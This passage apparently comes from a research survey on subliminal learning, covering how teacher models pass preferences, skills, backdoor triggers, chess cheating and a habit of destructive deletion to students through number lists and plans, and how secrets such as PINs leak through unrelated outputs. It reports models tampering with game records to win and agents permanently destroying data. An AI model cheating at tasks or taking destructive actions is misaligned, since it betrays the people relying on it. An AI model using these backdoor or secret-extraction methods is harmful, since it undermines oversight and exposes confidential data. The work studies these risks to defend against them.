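A student vector describes the difference between the start and end of training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* examines how the student changes in between. It uses the same approximation as the work on selecting existing text, with vectors $\phi(s)$ for the system prompt and $\psi(p,r)$ for the request and response. Let $d$ be $\phi$ for the trait prompt minus the average $\phi$ for several neutral prompts. The preference gap $G \approx \langle d,\psi(p,r)\rangle$ measures how much more probable the trait prompt makes a given list than the neutral prompts do on average.

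The student's position along $d$ is $c$, and its change over $T$ training steps is

$$c_T - c_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\gamma_t G_t + N_T$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\gamma_t$ measures how easily the weights can move the student along $d$, and $N_T$ collects everything else. Neither $\eta_t$ nor $\gamma_t$ can be negative, so lists with positive gaps push the student towards the trait. The student moves towards the trait overall if the sum is larger than the size of $N_T$. Whether the sum is that large in practice is an empirical question.

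A single list's gap is only weakly related to its effect on the student. Across 1,000 lists, the correlation between the gap and the effect of one training step was between 0.05 and 0.27 in Qwen and Llama. The researchers then sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained one student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was between 0.77 and 0.85. This shows that the effects of individual lists accumulate instead of cancelling out. It doesn't show that training amplifies the signal, because averaging over many lists would produce much of the increase anyway.

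A later experiment is better evidence that the gap has a causal effect. After each pass through the data, the researchers replaced 3,000 of a student's 10,000 lists, either with random ones or with those that had the largest gaps when measured on the current student. Choosing lists by gap produced a stronger preference in all six combinations of model and animal, although the gains ranged from 0.4 to 94 percentage points.

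The drift account helps explain why traits sometimes fail to pass between models. Before training, each student scored the lists from each teacher, and the researchers trained it on the quarter of the lists with the largest gaps. The table shows how often the students named owls after training.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
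| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

In five of the six pairs of different models, the selected lists had a larger average gap at the start than lists from the student's own model. Poor initial scores therefore can't explain most of the failures. Some students moved towards owls at first. Qwen students of the other two teachers had a positive drift after 25 steps that later shrank, and Gemma students were still drifting towards owls at step 500 but ended further from owls than they started. All of them learned to predict the lists almost perfectly. They seem to have found other ways to fit the numbers, so comparing vectors before training doesn't fully explain the failures.

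A student's drift coordinate can change even when its behaviour barely shows the trait. Llama students moved clearly along the direction for dogs but named dogs in fewer than 0.1% of answers. Measuring this movement could still help detect a trait before it becomes visible, and the same researchers built a defence that limits the movement during training.

### Related traits move together

A vector for one trait is likely to overlap with the vectors for similar traits, so a student should often acquire the neighbours as well. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested this in October with sets of 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours. They trained a student for each teacher trait $z$ and measured the change in every possible answer $z'$:

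$$SL(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}\right]$$

The average is over ten questions $q$, such as one asking for a favourite colour. A gain of 1 multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. In every case the teacher and student had the same base model.

The researchers ran the test under 30 conditions, with five models and several kinds of carrier data, including numbers, chemical symbols and code. In every condition, traits from the same group, such as shades of red, influenced each other more than traits from different groups did. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those cases, at least one of the traits that gained more was from the same group as the teacher's.

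One teacher preferred vermilion, but its student's log-probability for vermilion rose by only 0.16 relative to a control student, compared with 10.89 for red and 6.21 for scarlet. These three colors and a fourth red rose together for about the first 50 steps, before red and scarlet rose further. The same process may explain why some students of teachers that preferred wolves named wolverines.

Across the 30 colours, the early changes were mostly shared by all the students. Qwen's usual favourite colour is blue. After 43 steps, blue had become less likely for 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours had become more likely. Differences between the students appeared later.

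Zhao and Zhong also compared several proposed mechanisms with the full pattern of transfer in Qwen. They measured each teacher prompt's effect on the activations as a vector, added that vector to the base model and recorded which answers became more likely. In 12 settings, these changes correlated with actual transfer at between 0.35 and 0.81. Three measures based on entangled tokens did much worse, at between −0.13 and 0.44. These results favour the vector account, but they are only correlations, and adding the vector already partly imitates the teacher's prompt.

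Zhao and Zhong found that teachers whose prompts changed the number probabilities in similar ways tended to produce similar preferences in their students, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.72. This counts against a prediction in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*: if the teacher works like a random network, prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar numbers, and a small change to the numbers could lead the student to an unrelated animal.

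The links between traits and numbers can still be accidental. If a small vector changes the scores approximately linearly, two similar vectors will have similar effects on the numbers. A number such as 347 could become more common in both teachers' outputs even if it has no meaningful connection to red or vermilion.

Because of this overlap, the square table of students and traits can understate transfer. If red, scarlet and vermilion are all in the table, their influence on one another raises the average of the off-diagonal entries, which the estimate subtracts. A table of unrelated traits avoids this, but it would miss cases where a teacher that prefers vermilion produces a student that prefers red.

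## Transfer of skills, triggered behaviour and cheating

A preference for owls is easy to pass on partly because the base model needs only a short prompt to show it. Many traits that worry safety researchers take more than a short prompt to produce. A model with a secret loyalty, for example, would behave normally until a chance arose to promote a particular person or government, and it would need the skill to recognise that chance. Dubiński and colleagues consider such traits too hard to create and measure reliably, so in October 2026 they tested four artificial substitutes: a numerical skill, letter counting, a trigger that makes a model answer in French, and cheating at chess.

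### Preferences and concepts

A student that names owls as its favourite animal may have acquired a liking for them, or it may just have become more likely to mention owls when asked about animals. Most experiments can't distinguish these, because their teachers all love the animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026) adds teachers prompted to hate the animal or merely to think about it. The base model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both text and images, and each student trained on 100,000 lists of numbers.

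Students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. When asked which animal they hate, two of the three students of the cat-hating teacher almost never named cats, while the third did so 60% of the time. The teacher therefore passed on mainly the concept of a cat. By contrast, students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named them as favourites (0% and 3% respectively), compared with 9% and 65% for students of teachers that loved them.

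Training on numbers also changed how the students represented pictures. The researchers averaged each student's activations over 160 unrelated images, such as clouds and street scenes, and measured how far the average had moved towards images of the animal or colour in the student's trait. On average, the students moved 5.4% of the distance from images of other animals or colours to images of their own. Students of a teacher without a trait stayed close to zero. For owls and crimson, the movement was similar whether the teacher loved, hated or just thought about them.

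The researchers then used the students as the text encoder of an image generator, which turns a written prompt into activations for the generator. With students of the cat-loving teacher, the share of pictures with a cat rose by 16.5 percentage points on prompts about a loved animal and 25.2 points on prompts about a hated one. With students of the cat-hating teacher, it rose by 7.8 and 15.1 points. These students trailed by about as much on both kinds of prompt, whereas they should have caught up on the prompts about hated animals if hatred had passed too.

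Favourite colours and art styles hardly ever appeared in the pictures, although the students' representations had shifted towards them. The generator takes the colour of a dress mainly from the activations at the word "dress", whereas much of a student's change is the same at every token. Such a change can replace one animal with another but barely affects the colour of a dress.

The teacher's attitude leaves a trace in the student's weights, even though hatred rarely affected the students' answers about cats. The researchers ranked 12,688 English words by how strongly the LoRA weights push activations in each word's direction. In one version of this test, "disgusting" came first for all 19 students whose teachers hated their trait, and for none of the students with loving or neutral teachers. All the students trained on sampled tokens, and training on next-token probabilities might pass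 on more of the attitude.

### A random function

In their hardest test, Dubiński and colleagues used their small random neural network, whose function no model could have learned in pretraining. The network takes whole numbers between −50 and 50 and passes them through two hidden layers of 16 units each. For example, it turns −4, −16, −3, 25 into 5, 6, −3, 3.

The teacher, a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained on 50,000 such examples. It then wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. A filter removed any request or answer that contained a digit or a word from the prompt for the numerical task. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each point. The researchers deleted digits, number words such as "seven" and sign words such as "minus" from these probabilities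 before the student trained on them.

The main measure of success is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true outputs that the answers explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (t_n - a_n)^2}{\sum_n (t_n - m)^2}$$

Here $t_n$ is the true output for test question $n$, $a_n$ is the model's answer and $m$ is the average true output. Perfect answers score 1, always answering with the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The researchers calculated $R^2$ for each of the four outputs and took the mean.

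The student scored 0.38 and the teacher 0.92. The student's answers were off by 3.73 on average, compared with 5.46 for always giving the average and 1.05 for the teacher. A linear fit, which predicts each output from the best weighted sum of the four inputs, scored 0.27, so a student that scores higher must have learned something about the function that no weighted sum can express.

That result comes from the most successful of three random networks. The table gives $R^2$ for all three.

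| Random network | Linear fit | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 3 (main result) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

Across the three networks, the students average 0.28 and the linear fits 0.27, so the headline figure of 0.38 overstates the typical transfer. Still, every student clearly learned something about its function from its teacher, since the functions are arbitrary and it had no other source. The linear fits had 50,000 correct examples, while the students had none. All three students also beat the linear fit on the second output, which weighted sums predict poorly. The weaker replications mainly cast doubt on how much of the function's finer structure a student usually learns. A rough idea of which outputs rise with which inputs would account for most of these scores, and that is far short of the exact recall a memorised secret would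 require.

A student trained on the teacher's sampled tokens scored 0.00, but it learned to answer with four numbers separated by commas. Only 3 of the base model's 3,000 answers had this format. However, the base model also uses it when a system prompt asks for it, so the format is more like a love of owls than like the function itself.

### Letter counting

Sampled text was enough to transfer a skill when the student already had some of it. Dubiński and colleagues asked models to count how often a letter appears in a list of 11 to 13 words. The base model, again Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, got 27.3% right, and the teacher got 97.6% after training on 39,600 examples. The teacher then answered 11,000 Alpaca instructions, and the researchers removed any example with words related to counting letters or spelling.

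A student trained on these answers got 44.1% right. The control student, trained with the same settings on the base model's answers to the same 11,000 instructions, got 26.6%. The gain therefore came from something in the teacher's answers, not from extra practice at following instructions.

Restricting LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student made the transfer much stronger. The teacher scored 95.2% and the student scored 59.8%, closing nearly half the gap between the base model and the teacher. The researchers don't know why the restriction helps, and developers don't normally train this way.

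They also trained a different model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, on the Qwen teacher's answers. It got 9.5% right, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. This matches the usual finding that traits pass poorly between different base models, but the training may also have failed because Nemotron started with almost no ability to strengthen, whereas the Qwen student had a good deal. The test has equal numbers of questions for each correct answer from 0 to 10, so a model that always gave the same answer would get one in eleven right, or 9.1%. Direct training took Nemotron to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

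Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that skill at multiple-choice tests can also pass through numbers. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B teacher on science questions and had it write 3,000 number lists. After training on these lists, a smaller student, Qwen3-0.6B, improved from 50.0% to 56.3% on unseen questions from the same test, ARC-Challenge. A student trained on lists from a teacher without the science training fell to 47.4%.

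The gap of nearly nine points is interesting because the teacher and student were different models. But the researchers trained most students only once, and the student may have learned a habit that helps with multiple-choice questions in general rather than any science. The results on GPQA, a harder test, are much weaker evidence because the same student answered seven more of the 198 questions correctly than before training, and the control student answered four more.

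### Prompts and steering vectors

These skills would be no harder to transfer than a preference if a prompt could produce them, but prompts barely helped with letter counting. Dubiński and colleagues tried six written instructions. The best one told the model to scan the text one character at a time and raised accuracy from 27.3% to 29.8%. Including solved examples in the prompt made the model worse.

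No prompt worked for the random function either. With a description of the network's structure, the average error was 12.30. With 128 solved examples it was 5.59, still slightly worse than always answering with the average. None of the prompts listed the network's 420 weights, so the tests don't rule out a prompt that works. But a model that has to answer immediately probably couldn't do the arithmetic even with the weights.

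Steering vectors are a stronger test, because Blank and colleagues proposed that students learn a steering vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA fine-tuning often amounts to adding a constant vector, and that training such a vector from scratch can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues did this for both skills. They froze the base model and trained a vector of 2,048 numbers on correct examples of the task. They added it at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. The vector is the same for every question, so the model's own layers still have to do the calculation.

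On the random function, the vector did as well as the student. The researchers then changed the inputs. They added 0.5 to every number, or wrote the original numbers out in English words. These are the $R^2$ scores for the third network:

| Inputs | Linear fit | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, as in the teacher's training | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Whole numbers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
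| Whole numbers in English words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

With 0.5 added, the student and the teacher each kept about 76% of their original score, while the vector kept 28%. The student seems to have learned some of the teacher's way of calculating, including its ability to handle unfamiliar inputs.

The results for letter counting were similar. The best vector reached 48.8%, better than the student with LoRA on all layers but worse than the one with LoRA on attention layers only. The researchers then used lists where the correct count was between 11 and 15, higher than any in the teacher's training. The attention-only student got 11.1% of these right, the base model 0.1% and the vector none.

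These comparisons are evidence that a single vector at a single layer doesn't explain the effect, but they don't rule out the vector account in general. The vectors were trained on thousands of correct examples in one fixed format, which may have tied them to that format, whereas the students were trained on ordinary text. A closer test would be to train a vector on the teacher's word lists, preferably at several layers, and compare its performance on unfamiliar inputs with the student's.

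### A trigger for French

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. To pass one on, the teacher has to transmit both the behaviour and its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise, using 226 examples with female names, 226 with male names and 2,057 without a name. The three teachers they trained this way answered in French to 95.5% of prompts with female names and to none of the others.

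Each teacher then continued 200,000 lists of numbers. The researchers discarded answers that the base model would have written identically and kept the half of the rest that were most characteristic of the teacher, which left about 90,000 lists. This filtering probably strengthened the signal, so the result is less representative of accidental transfer. Each student trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities, restricted to the 29 tokens that appear in number lists.

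The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and never to prompts with a male name or no name. A general drift towards French would have affected those other prompts too, so they serve as a control within each student. The students also answered in French to prompts with female names outside the teacher's training data (20.2%) and to prompts with different wording (17.3%). Rates for individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

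The students had seen no names and no French, so they can't have inferred the rule from examples. The calculation for the first training step suggests how they could learn it anyway, since the changes in the teacher include the link between female names and French.

The backdoor also passed through sampled numbers, but this took far more data. One student trained on 4.5 million lists and first answered in French after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French answers after female names peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. This student had a different kind of teacher, a copy of the base model with a steering vector. A constant vector can apparently create a conditional behaviour, presumably because later layers combine it with information about the name. Wang and colleagues had already found that a constant vector can reproduce a backdoor, so the French result is compatible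 with the vector account.

Success depended heavily on the LoRA setup. At rank 8, training all the layers instead of only the attention layers reduced the rate to 1% or less. Some students that never answered in French had still become relatively more likely to do so after a female name, so counting French answers can miss partial transfer.

Other attempts to pass on a backdoor have had mixed results. The forum post *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning* describes a Llama 3.1 8B teacher that talked about owls when a prompt began with "mango". Its students trained on its ordinary answers to prompts without that word, after a filter had discarded answers that mentioned mangoes or owls. The students named owls more often than the controls did, but "mango" made them less likely to do so. Some of the discarded answers showed that the teacher sometimes talked about owls without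 the trigger, so the students may have learned an ordinary preference for owls from it.

In the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger. Students trained on sampled text or numbers refused 1.7% of such requests, no more than before training. Students trained on next-token probabilities refused 20.5% on average and up to 85.5%. The highest rate occurred when the trigger was made of common words such as "name" and "many" and the training data consisted of ordinary questions. Those questions would have contained parts of the trigger, and the probabilities could include the opening words of a refusal, so the student may have learned much of the rule directly.

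The failure with sampled tokens is consistent with the French result. Each of these students trained on only 3,000 examples, and the French student needed about a thousand times as many before it showed the behaviour. Mansurov and colleagues also trained every weight, which may weaken the transfer of backdoors, judging by how LoRA on all layers affected the French students.

Adding harmless data can also determine whether a student learns a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that datasets in which every example contained the trigger had little effect on their own. The model learned the triggered behaviour only after the researchers mixed in similar examples without the trigger or the trait. This happened in several settings, including the subliminal transfer of backdoors. They suggest that the model links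 the trait to the task as a whole when the trigger and the task always appear together, and that examples of the same task without the trait lead it to link the trait to the trigger instead.

### Cheating at chess

The last experiment by Dubiński and colleagues tests cheating, which is closer to the behaviour that developers worry about. In a test called ctfish, a model plays chess against a program that it can beat only by cheating, for example by tampering with the record of the game. The researchers used an automated search for a steering vector that would make Qwen3.6-27B cheat as often and as successfully as possible. With this vector, the teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them.

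The steered teacher then continued lists of numbers. The filter kept 100,000 answers that contained only numbers in the requested format, and three students trained on the teacher's probabilities for number tokens. Afterwards, they tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The base model tried to cheat in 10.9%. One control student had trained on numbers from the unsteered model, and others on numbers from teachers with random steering vectors of the same strength. None tried to cheat in more than 7.3% of games.

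The rates are imprecise because each student played only 64 games, but the three students' results (62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%) are all far above the controls'. The other language model that judged what counted as an attempt had also scored the teacher during the search for the vector. The wins are an independent check, since a model can't win without cheating.

Training probably did not teach the students how to cheat. The base model already tried to cheat in about one game in nine, so it had some idea how, and training may just have made the students more willing. In this, the chess result is closer to the owl result than to the random-function result. A single vector also produced the teacher's behaviour, which is the case the vector account explains best. The result does show that training on numbers can affect what a model does over many steps in an interactive task. The students also reasoned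 before acting in the chess games, although the teacher had written its numbers with reasoning switched off.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, report a related result for a tendency to delete things. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was the right choice, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as listing files, and a filter discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe". They tested students trained on the remaining plans in a simulated system where the students' actions took effect and they could look up information before acting. The students permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the base model.

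This result is more convincing because of a control whose teacher trained on the same tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion. Students of the deleting teacher made a destructive first real choice more often than the base model by 21.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for the control. In a simpler test where models had to commit to an action at once, even a student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks was 15.2 points above the base model. Much of the apparent transfer in that test was therefore a side effect of learning to write short, decisive plans. A triggered version of the deletion habit did not pass to students, but the teacher had learned it poorly.

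Plans for computer tasks are less neutral than numbers, and the filtering itself may have helped pass on the trait. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teachers' plans but almost none of the controls', so the two sets of remaining plans covered different mixes of tasks. A student could in principle learn from that difference even if every remaining plan was harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because in larger models the filter kept most of the plans and the students still became more destructive.

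## Whether memorised secrets are transmitted

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, ran the most direct test of whether a student model can learn an exact secret such as a password.

### Passwords in a system prompt

Roger gave a Qwen2.5 chat model a system prompt that listed eight passwords, each a random UUID (an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits). This prompted model was the teacher, and the student was the same model with an empty system prompt. The student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the Alpaca instructions that Dubiński and colleagues also used. Roger then asked the student questions such as "what is password2?" and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer.

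Training did not make the correct password more likely in any of the student models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. The password's negative log-probability stayed at around 100, as it did for random identifiers that had never been in the prompt. Guessing evenly among all validly formatted UUIDs would score 85, so the students did worse than someone who knew only the format.

The passwords may have been too long, so Roger also tried pairs of short ones. One run used the first word as the secret and the second as the control, and another run swapped them, which cancels out any general effect of training. This time some secrets were transmitted, depending on the wording. The prompt "you like" followed by the word, tested with a question about what the model likes, worked far better than "password=" tested with a question about the password. Words more closely related to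 the model's personality were also transmitted more easily, and larger models picked up more.

A likely reason for the difference between the two wordings is that telling a model what it likes affects many of its answers, whereas giving it a password affects hardly any until someone asks for it. Length can't explain the difference, because in both cases the student only has to learn which of two words was in the prompt.

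Roger warned that the successful follow-ups might be ordinary distillation. The Alpaca answers may include some about animals or numbers, and no test used a different base model. This objection does not apply to the failure with long passwords, since related text would only have made the student's task easier.

A more serious limitation is that the teacher was given the secret in a prompt. Its weights were still those of the base model, so the calculation for the first training step didn't directly apply. A laboratory's model would have learned its secrets through training, so Roger's result is only weak evidence about that case.

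### How much sampled text can reveal

A student can't learn more about a secret from a text than the text contains. Let $S$ be the secret and $Y$ all the text that the teacher samples. Their mutual information, $I(S;Y)$, is the amount by which reading $Y$ reduces a reader's uncertainty about $S$, on average. If $P_s$ is the teacher with secret $s$ and $Q$ is any model without it, then

$$I(S;Y) \le \mathbb{E}_s \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_s(\cdot\mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

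The right-hand side adds up, token by token, how far the secret shifts the teacher's predictions. The bound also limits how much the student can learn about the secret, because training computes the student's weights from the text, and no computation on the text alone can add information about the secret. Training on the same lists ten times instead of once doesn't raise this limit, and neither does filtering them, provided the filter doesn't use the secret.

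With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A random UUID has 122 random bits, or about 85 nats. Suppose that a secret shifts the teacher's predictions by 0.00001 nats per token. Ten million tokens could then carry at most 100 nats, just enough for one UUID and far short of the 676 nats in Roger's eight. One million tokens could carry at most 10 nats. Fano's inequality, which links information to the chance of a correct guess, then limits the student to naming the whole identifier about 13% of the time, however cleverly it learns:

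$$\Pr[\text{correct}] \le \frac{I + \ln 2}{H} = \frac{10 + 0.69}{84.6} \approx 0.13$$

Here $H$ is the information in the secret.

A preference should be much easier to transmit than a memorised secret. The losses that Blank and colleagues measured imply that a cat-loving prompt shifted Qwen's number lists by about 0.14 nats per token, 14,000 times the assumed figure. Picking one animal out of a hundred takes only 4.6 nats. Much of the shift would be the same for any beloved animal and so doesn't distinguish cats from the others, but over 10,000 lists even a small remainder is more than enough to identify the animal.

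The 0.00001 figure is an assumption, and it is much too low for some secrets. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (November 2026), Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. They threw out every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit.

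They then tried to work out the PIN from the remaining lists. They tested each candidate by inserting it into the same system prompt and computing the probability the model then assigned to the lists. Testing all 10,000 candidates on 20 lists would take 200,000 runs of the model for each PIN, so they used a search that narrowed the candidates to about 300. With roughly 20 lists per PIN, the correct PIN ranked first in 24 of 50 cases and in the top five in 36.

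A PIN holds 9.2 nats. By Fano's inequality, a success rate of 48% means that the lists contained at least 3.7 of them. Twenty lists come to about 1,000 tokens, so the leak was at least 0.0037 nats per token, hundreds of times the assumed value. (The filter may have contributed a little. It used the true PIN, so the absence of similar numbers in the surviving lists is itself a clue, although the attack didn't exploit it.)

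This was a favourable case for a leak, because the secret and the output were both numbers and the PIN was in the model's context throughout. A linear classifier could predict the PIN's first digit with 97.8% accuracy from the model's activations as it began its answer. A secret in trained weights may be much less active while the model writes something unrelated. The leak also depended on the task and the model. Lists of numbers from 1 to 10 were nearly identical whatever the PIN and revealed nothing. In smaller tests on six PINs each, the attack recovered one PIN from Phi-3.5-Mini and none from OLMo-2-7B.

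Still, at the rate measured in Qwen3-8B, 23,000 tokens could hold a whole UUID, so we can't safely attribute a student's failure to learn a secret to too little information.

### Information without learning

Bhardwaj and colleagues did not train a student model. They decoded the number lists with the victim model itself, because only that model shows exactly how each PIN would change its numbers. The attack worked much less well when they scored Qwen's lists with Phi or OLMo. The attacker also had a list of possible secrets to test one at a time. A student has no such list, and nothing in its training indicates that the slight excess of some digits is a clue to a password.

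The product of two large primes contains all the information needed to find them, yet nobody learns the primes by reading it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which counts how many facts a model can absorb through small changes to its weights, makes a similar distinction. It gives an upper limit on capacity, which learners may not reach.

Gradient descent makes whatever change fits the training text most easily. If memorising a PIN makes the teacher write the digit 7 slightly more often, the easiest change for the student is probably to write 7 slightly more often too, without storing the PIN or linking it to the word "password". A preference for cats is easier to learn because the base model already has a direction for cats that affects both its numbers and its answers about animals, while it has no such direction for a particular UUID.

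How far the student's first step moves it towards a secret in the teacher's weights depends on how much the secret affects the training text. A link from "password2" to a string of digits may have little effect on number lists, in which case the student gets almost no push towards it. In the two-weight example, the training input likewise did not show which weight the teacher had changed.

### Why next-token probabilities escape the bound

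The bound limits what a reader can learn from random draws. A student that trains on soft labels sees the probabilities themselves, which can reveal far more. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.500317, and the last three digits are a secret. A thousand flips would reveal almost nothing about those digits, but anyone who sees the probability written out can read them.

The soft labels for a single token could contain an entire secret even if the secret changes the teacher's predictions only slightly, provided the probabilities are stored precisely enough. Storing 32 probabilities at 16 bits each gives up to 512 bits per token, four times the 128 bits in a UUID.

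Roger's students trained on soft labels, which in principle gave them access to all eight passwords, so the information bound doesn't explain their failure. The training signal for learning the passwords was probably too weak. A prompt full of identifiers may shift the model's answers in several ways, but most of the shift would be the same whichever identifiers the prompt contained. A student can reduce its loss a good deal by imitating a model that has passwords, without learning which ones, because the specific digits make very little difference to an answer about cooking or history.

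### Recovering memorised labels

Soft labels can transmit memorised data under favourable conditions. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (June 2025), Behrens and Zdeborová trained teachers on data with no pattern to learn, so the teachers could only memorise the answers. In the simplest example, the data were random points on a plane, each randomly given one of three labels. The teacher, a small neural network, memorised every label. The student then trained on the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the points and was tested on the other 40%.

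No pattern connects the points, so a student trained on the plain labels classified about 30% of the points it hadn't seen correctly, which is chance. With soft labels, the student got about 50% right. The teacher's decision boundaries had bent to fit every point, including those the student never saw, and its probabilities at nearby points partly reflected those boundaries.

The second test used a real rule, addition modulo 113, in which results start again from 0 after 112. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the teacher, a one-layer transformer, trained on 30% of them. Networks often memorise such sums long before they learn the rule, so the researchers could stop training a teacher while it still relied mostly on memorisation. Its student trained on some of the memorised sums and did better on the rest of them than on sums the teacher had never seen. When the student trained on enough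 of the memorised sums, it got all the remaining ones right, but it only matched the teacher on the unseen sums.

That comparison matters because a student that had worked out the rule would have done well on both. The leak also depended on temperature. At a temperature of 10, which makes the small probabilities more visible, the student copied what its teacher had memorised. At 0.1, where soft labels are almost the same as plain ones, its accuracy didn't depend on which teacher it had.

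For a simple linear classifier the researchers could say when a student recovers everything. The classifier has $d$ weights $w$ and gives each input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$, whose sign is the answer. Suppose the teacher has memorised $n$ random examples and the student sees the teacher's scores for a fraction $\rho$ of them. Each score is one linear equation in the $d$ unknown weights, so the student can solve for all of them once

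$$\rho n \ge d$$

The student then has an exact copy of the teacher, including the answers it never saw. But a linear classifier can memorise only about $2d$ random labels, so the student can fully recover a memorised set only if $n$ is between $d/\rho$ and $2d$. With 1,600 weights ($d$) and 80% of the examples ($\rho$), the lower threshold is 2,000 examples in theory. In the experiment, the student's accuracy on the held-out 20% passed 99% at about that point. Below the threshold, the student still recovered some of the labels.

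In networks with a hidden layer, some students memorised the soft labels they saw and got only a modest share of the ones they had not seen right. Other students, trained on more data, jumped to 100% on both, apparently because they had learned the teacher's whole function.

The test closest to a language model used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with an output layer that chose among 1,000 classes. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a random class. These are the students' results on the sequences they didn't train on:

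| Share of the teacher's sequences seen | Correct on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would give 0.1%. Arbitrary facts did pass between the language models, which is the best evidence that memorised data can reach a student that never sees it.

The experiments by Behrens and Zdeborová are much weaker evidence about number lists and passwords. In every test, the student's training inputs looked just like the secret ones. With three numbers per sequence drawn from about a thousand, each number would appear in around 18 of the 6,000 sequences, so the student saw how the teacher responded to most of the numbers in a hidden sequence. A laboratory would repeat this by accident only if it released its model's full probabilities on other confidential questions of the same type.

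Ten million tokens with 32 probabilities each provide many equations, but only those involving the weights that hold the secret are useful. In the linear test, the inputs were random in every direction, so every weight affected the scores, whereas lists of numbers use only a small part of what a language model can do. Keeping only the top few tokens, as experimenters usually do with language models, may also remove part of the secret. In the hidden-layer networks, deleting the smallest entries from each soft label lowered the student's accuracy on hidden data.

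### Memorised text and training examples

Roger's test did not cover secrets in trained weights, but research on privacy offers evidence about them. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-weight Pythia model on a million passages from the web. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens of it, wrote the next 50 exactly. They then trained a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model on the large model's soft labels for the same passages, and a second copy of the small model on the passages in the ordinary way.

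The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not. The student memorised only 18 of them, less than 1%, even though it had trained on the same text. Overall, it memorised less than half as much as the ordinary small model. Almost everything it memorised was easy, predictable text that both other models had memorised too. Random passwords and precise recipes for data mixtures are hard to predict, so a student would probably not pick them up this way.

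Students that trained on text written by the teacher inherited 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorised passages as students that trained on its probabilities. This is the opposite of the usual finding that probabilities, or soft labels, transmit more. The likely reason is that the teacher sometimes writes out a passage it has memorised, and the student then trains on the secret itself. A filter can catch these passages, at least if the people who build it know what to look for.

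The teacher and student were different sizes and therefore had different base models, so the experiment doesn't test subliminal learning. A student with the teacher's base model might inherit more. But the student in this experiment was trained on text that contained the secret, which ought to help much more than sharing a base model.

Test answers behave in a similar way. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (*Data Laundering*, 2025) warned that a teacher trained on a benchmark's answers could raise a student's score through distillation, even if the student never saw the answers. Luo and colleagues (*Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, 2026) tested this on eight classification benchmarks and found a statistically significant gain on only two. On two others, where the effect had been negligible, it grew when they made the training data less like the test. Using dissimilar data therefore does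 not always prevent a leak, though these students still trained on classification tasks, not arbitrary numbers.

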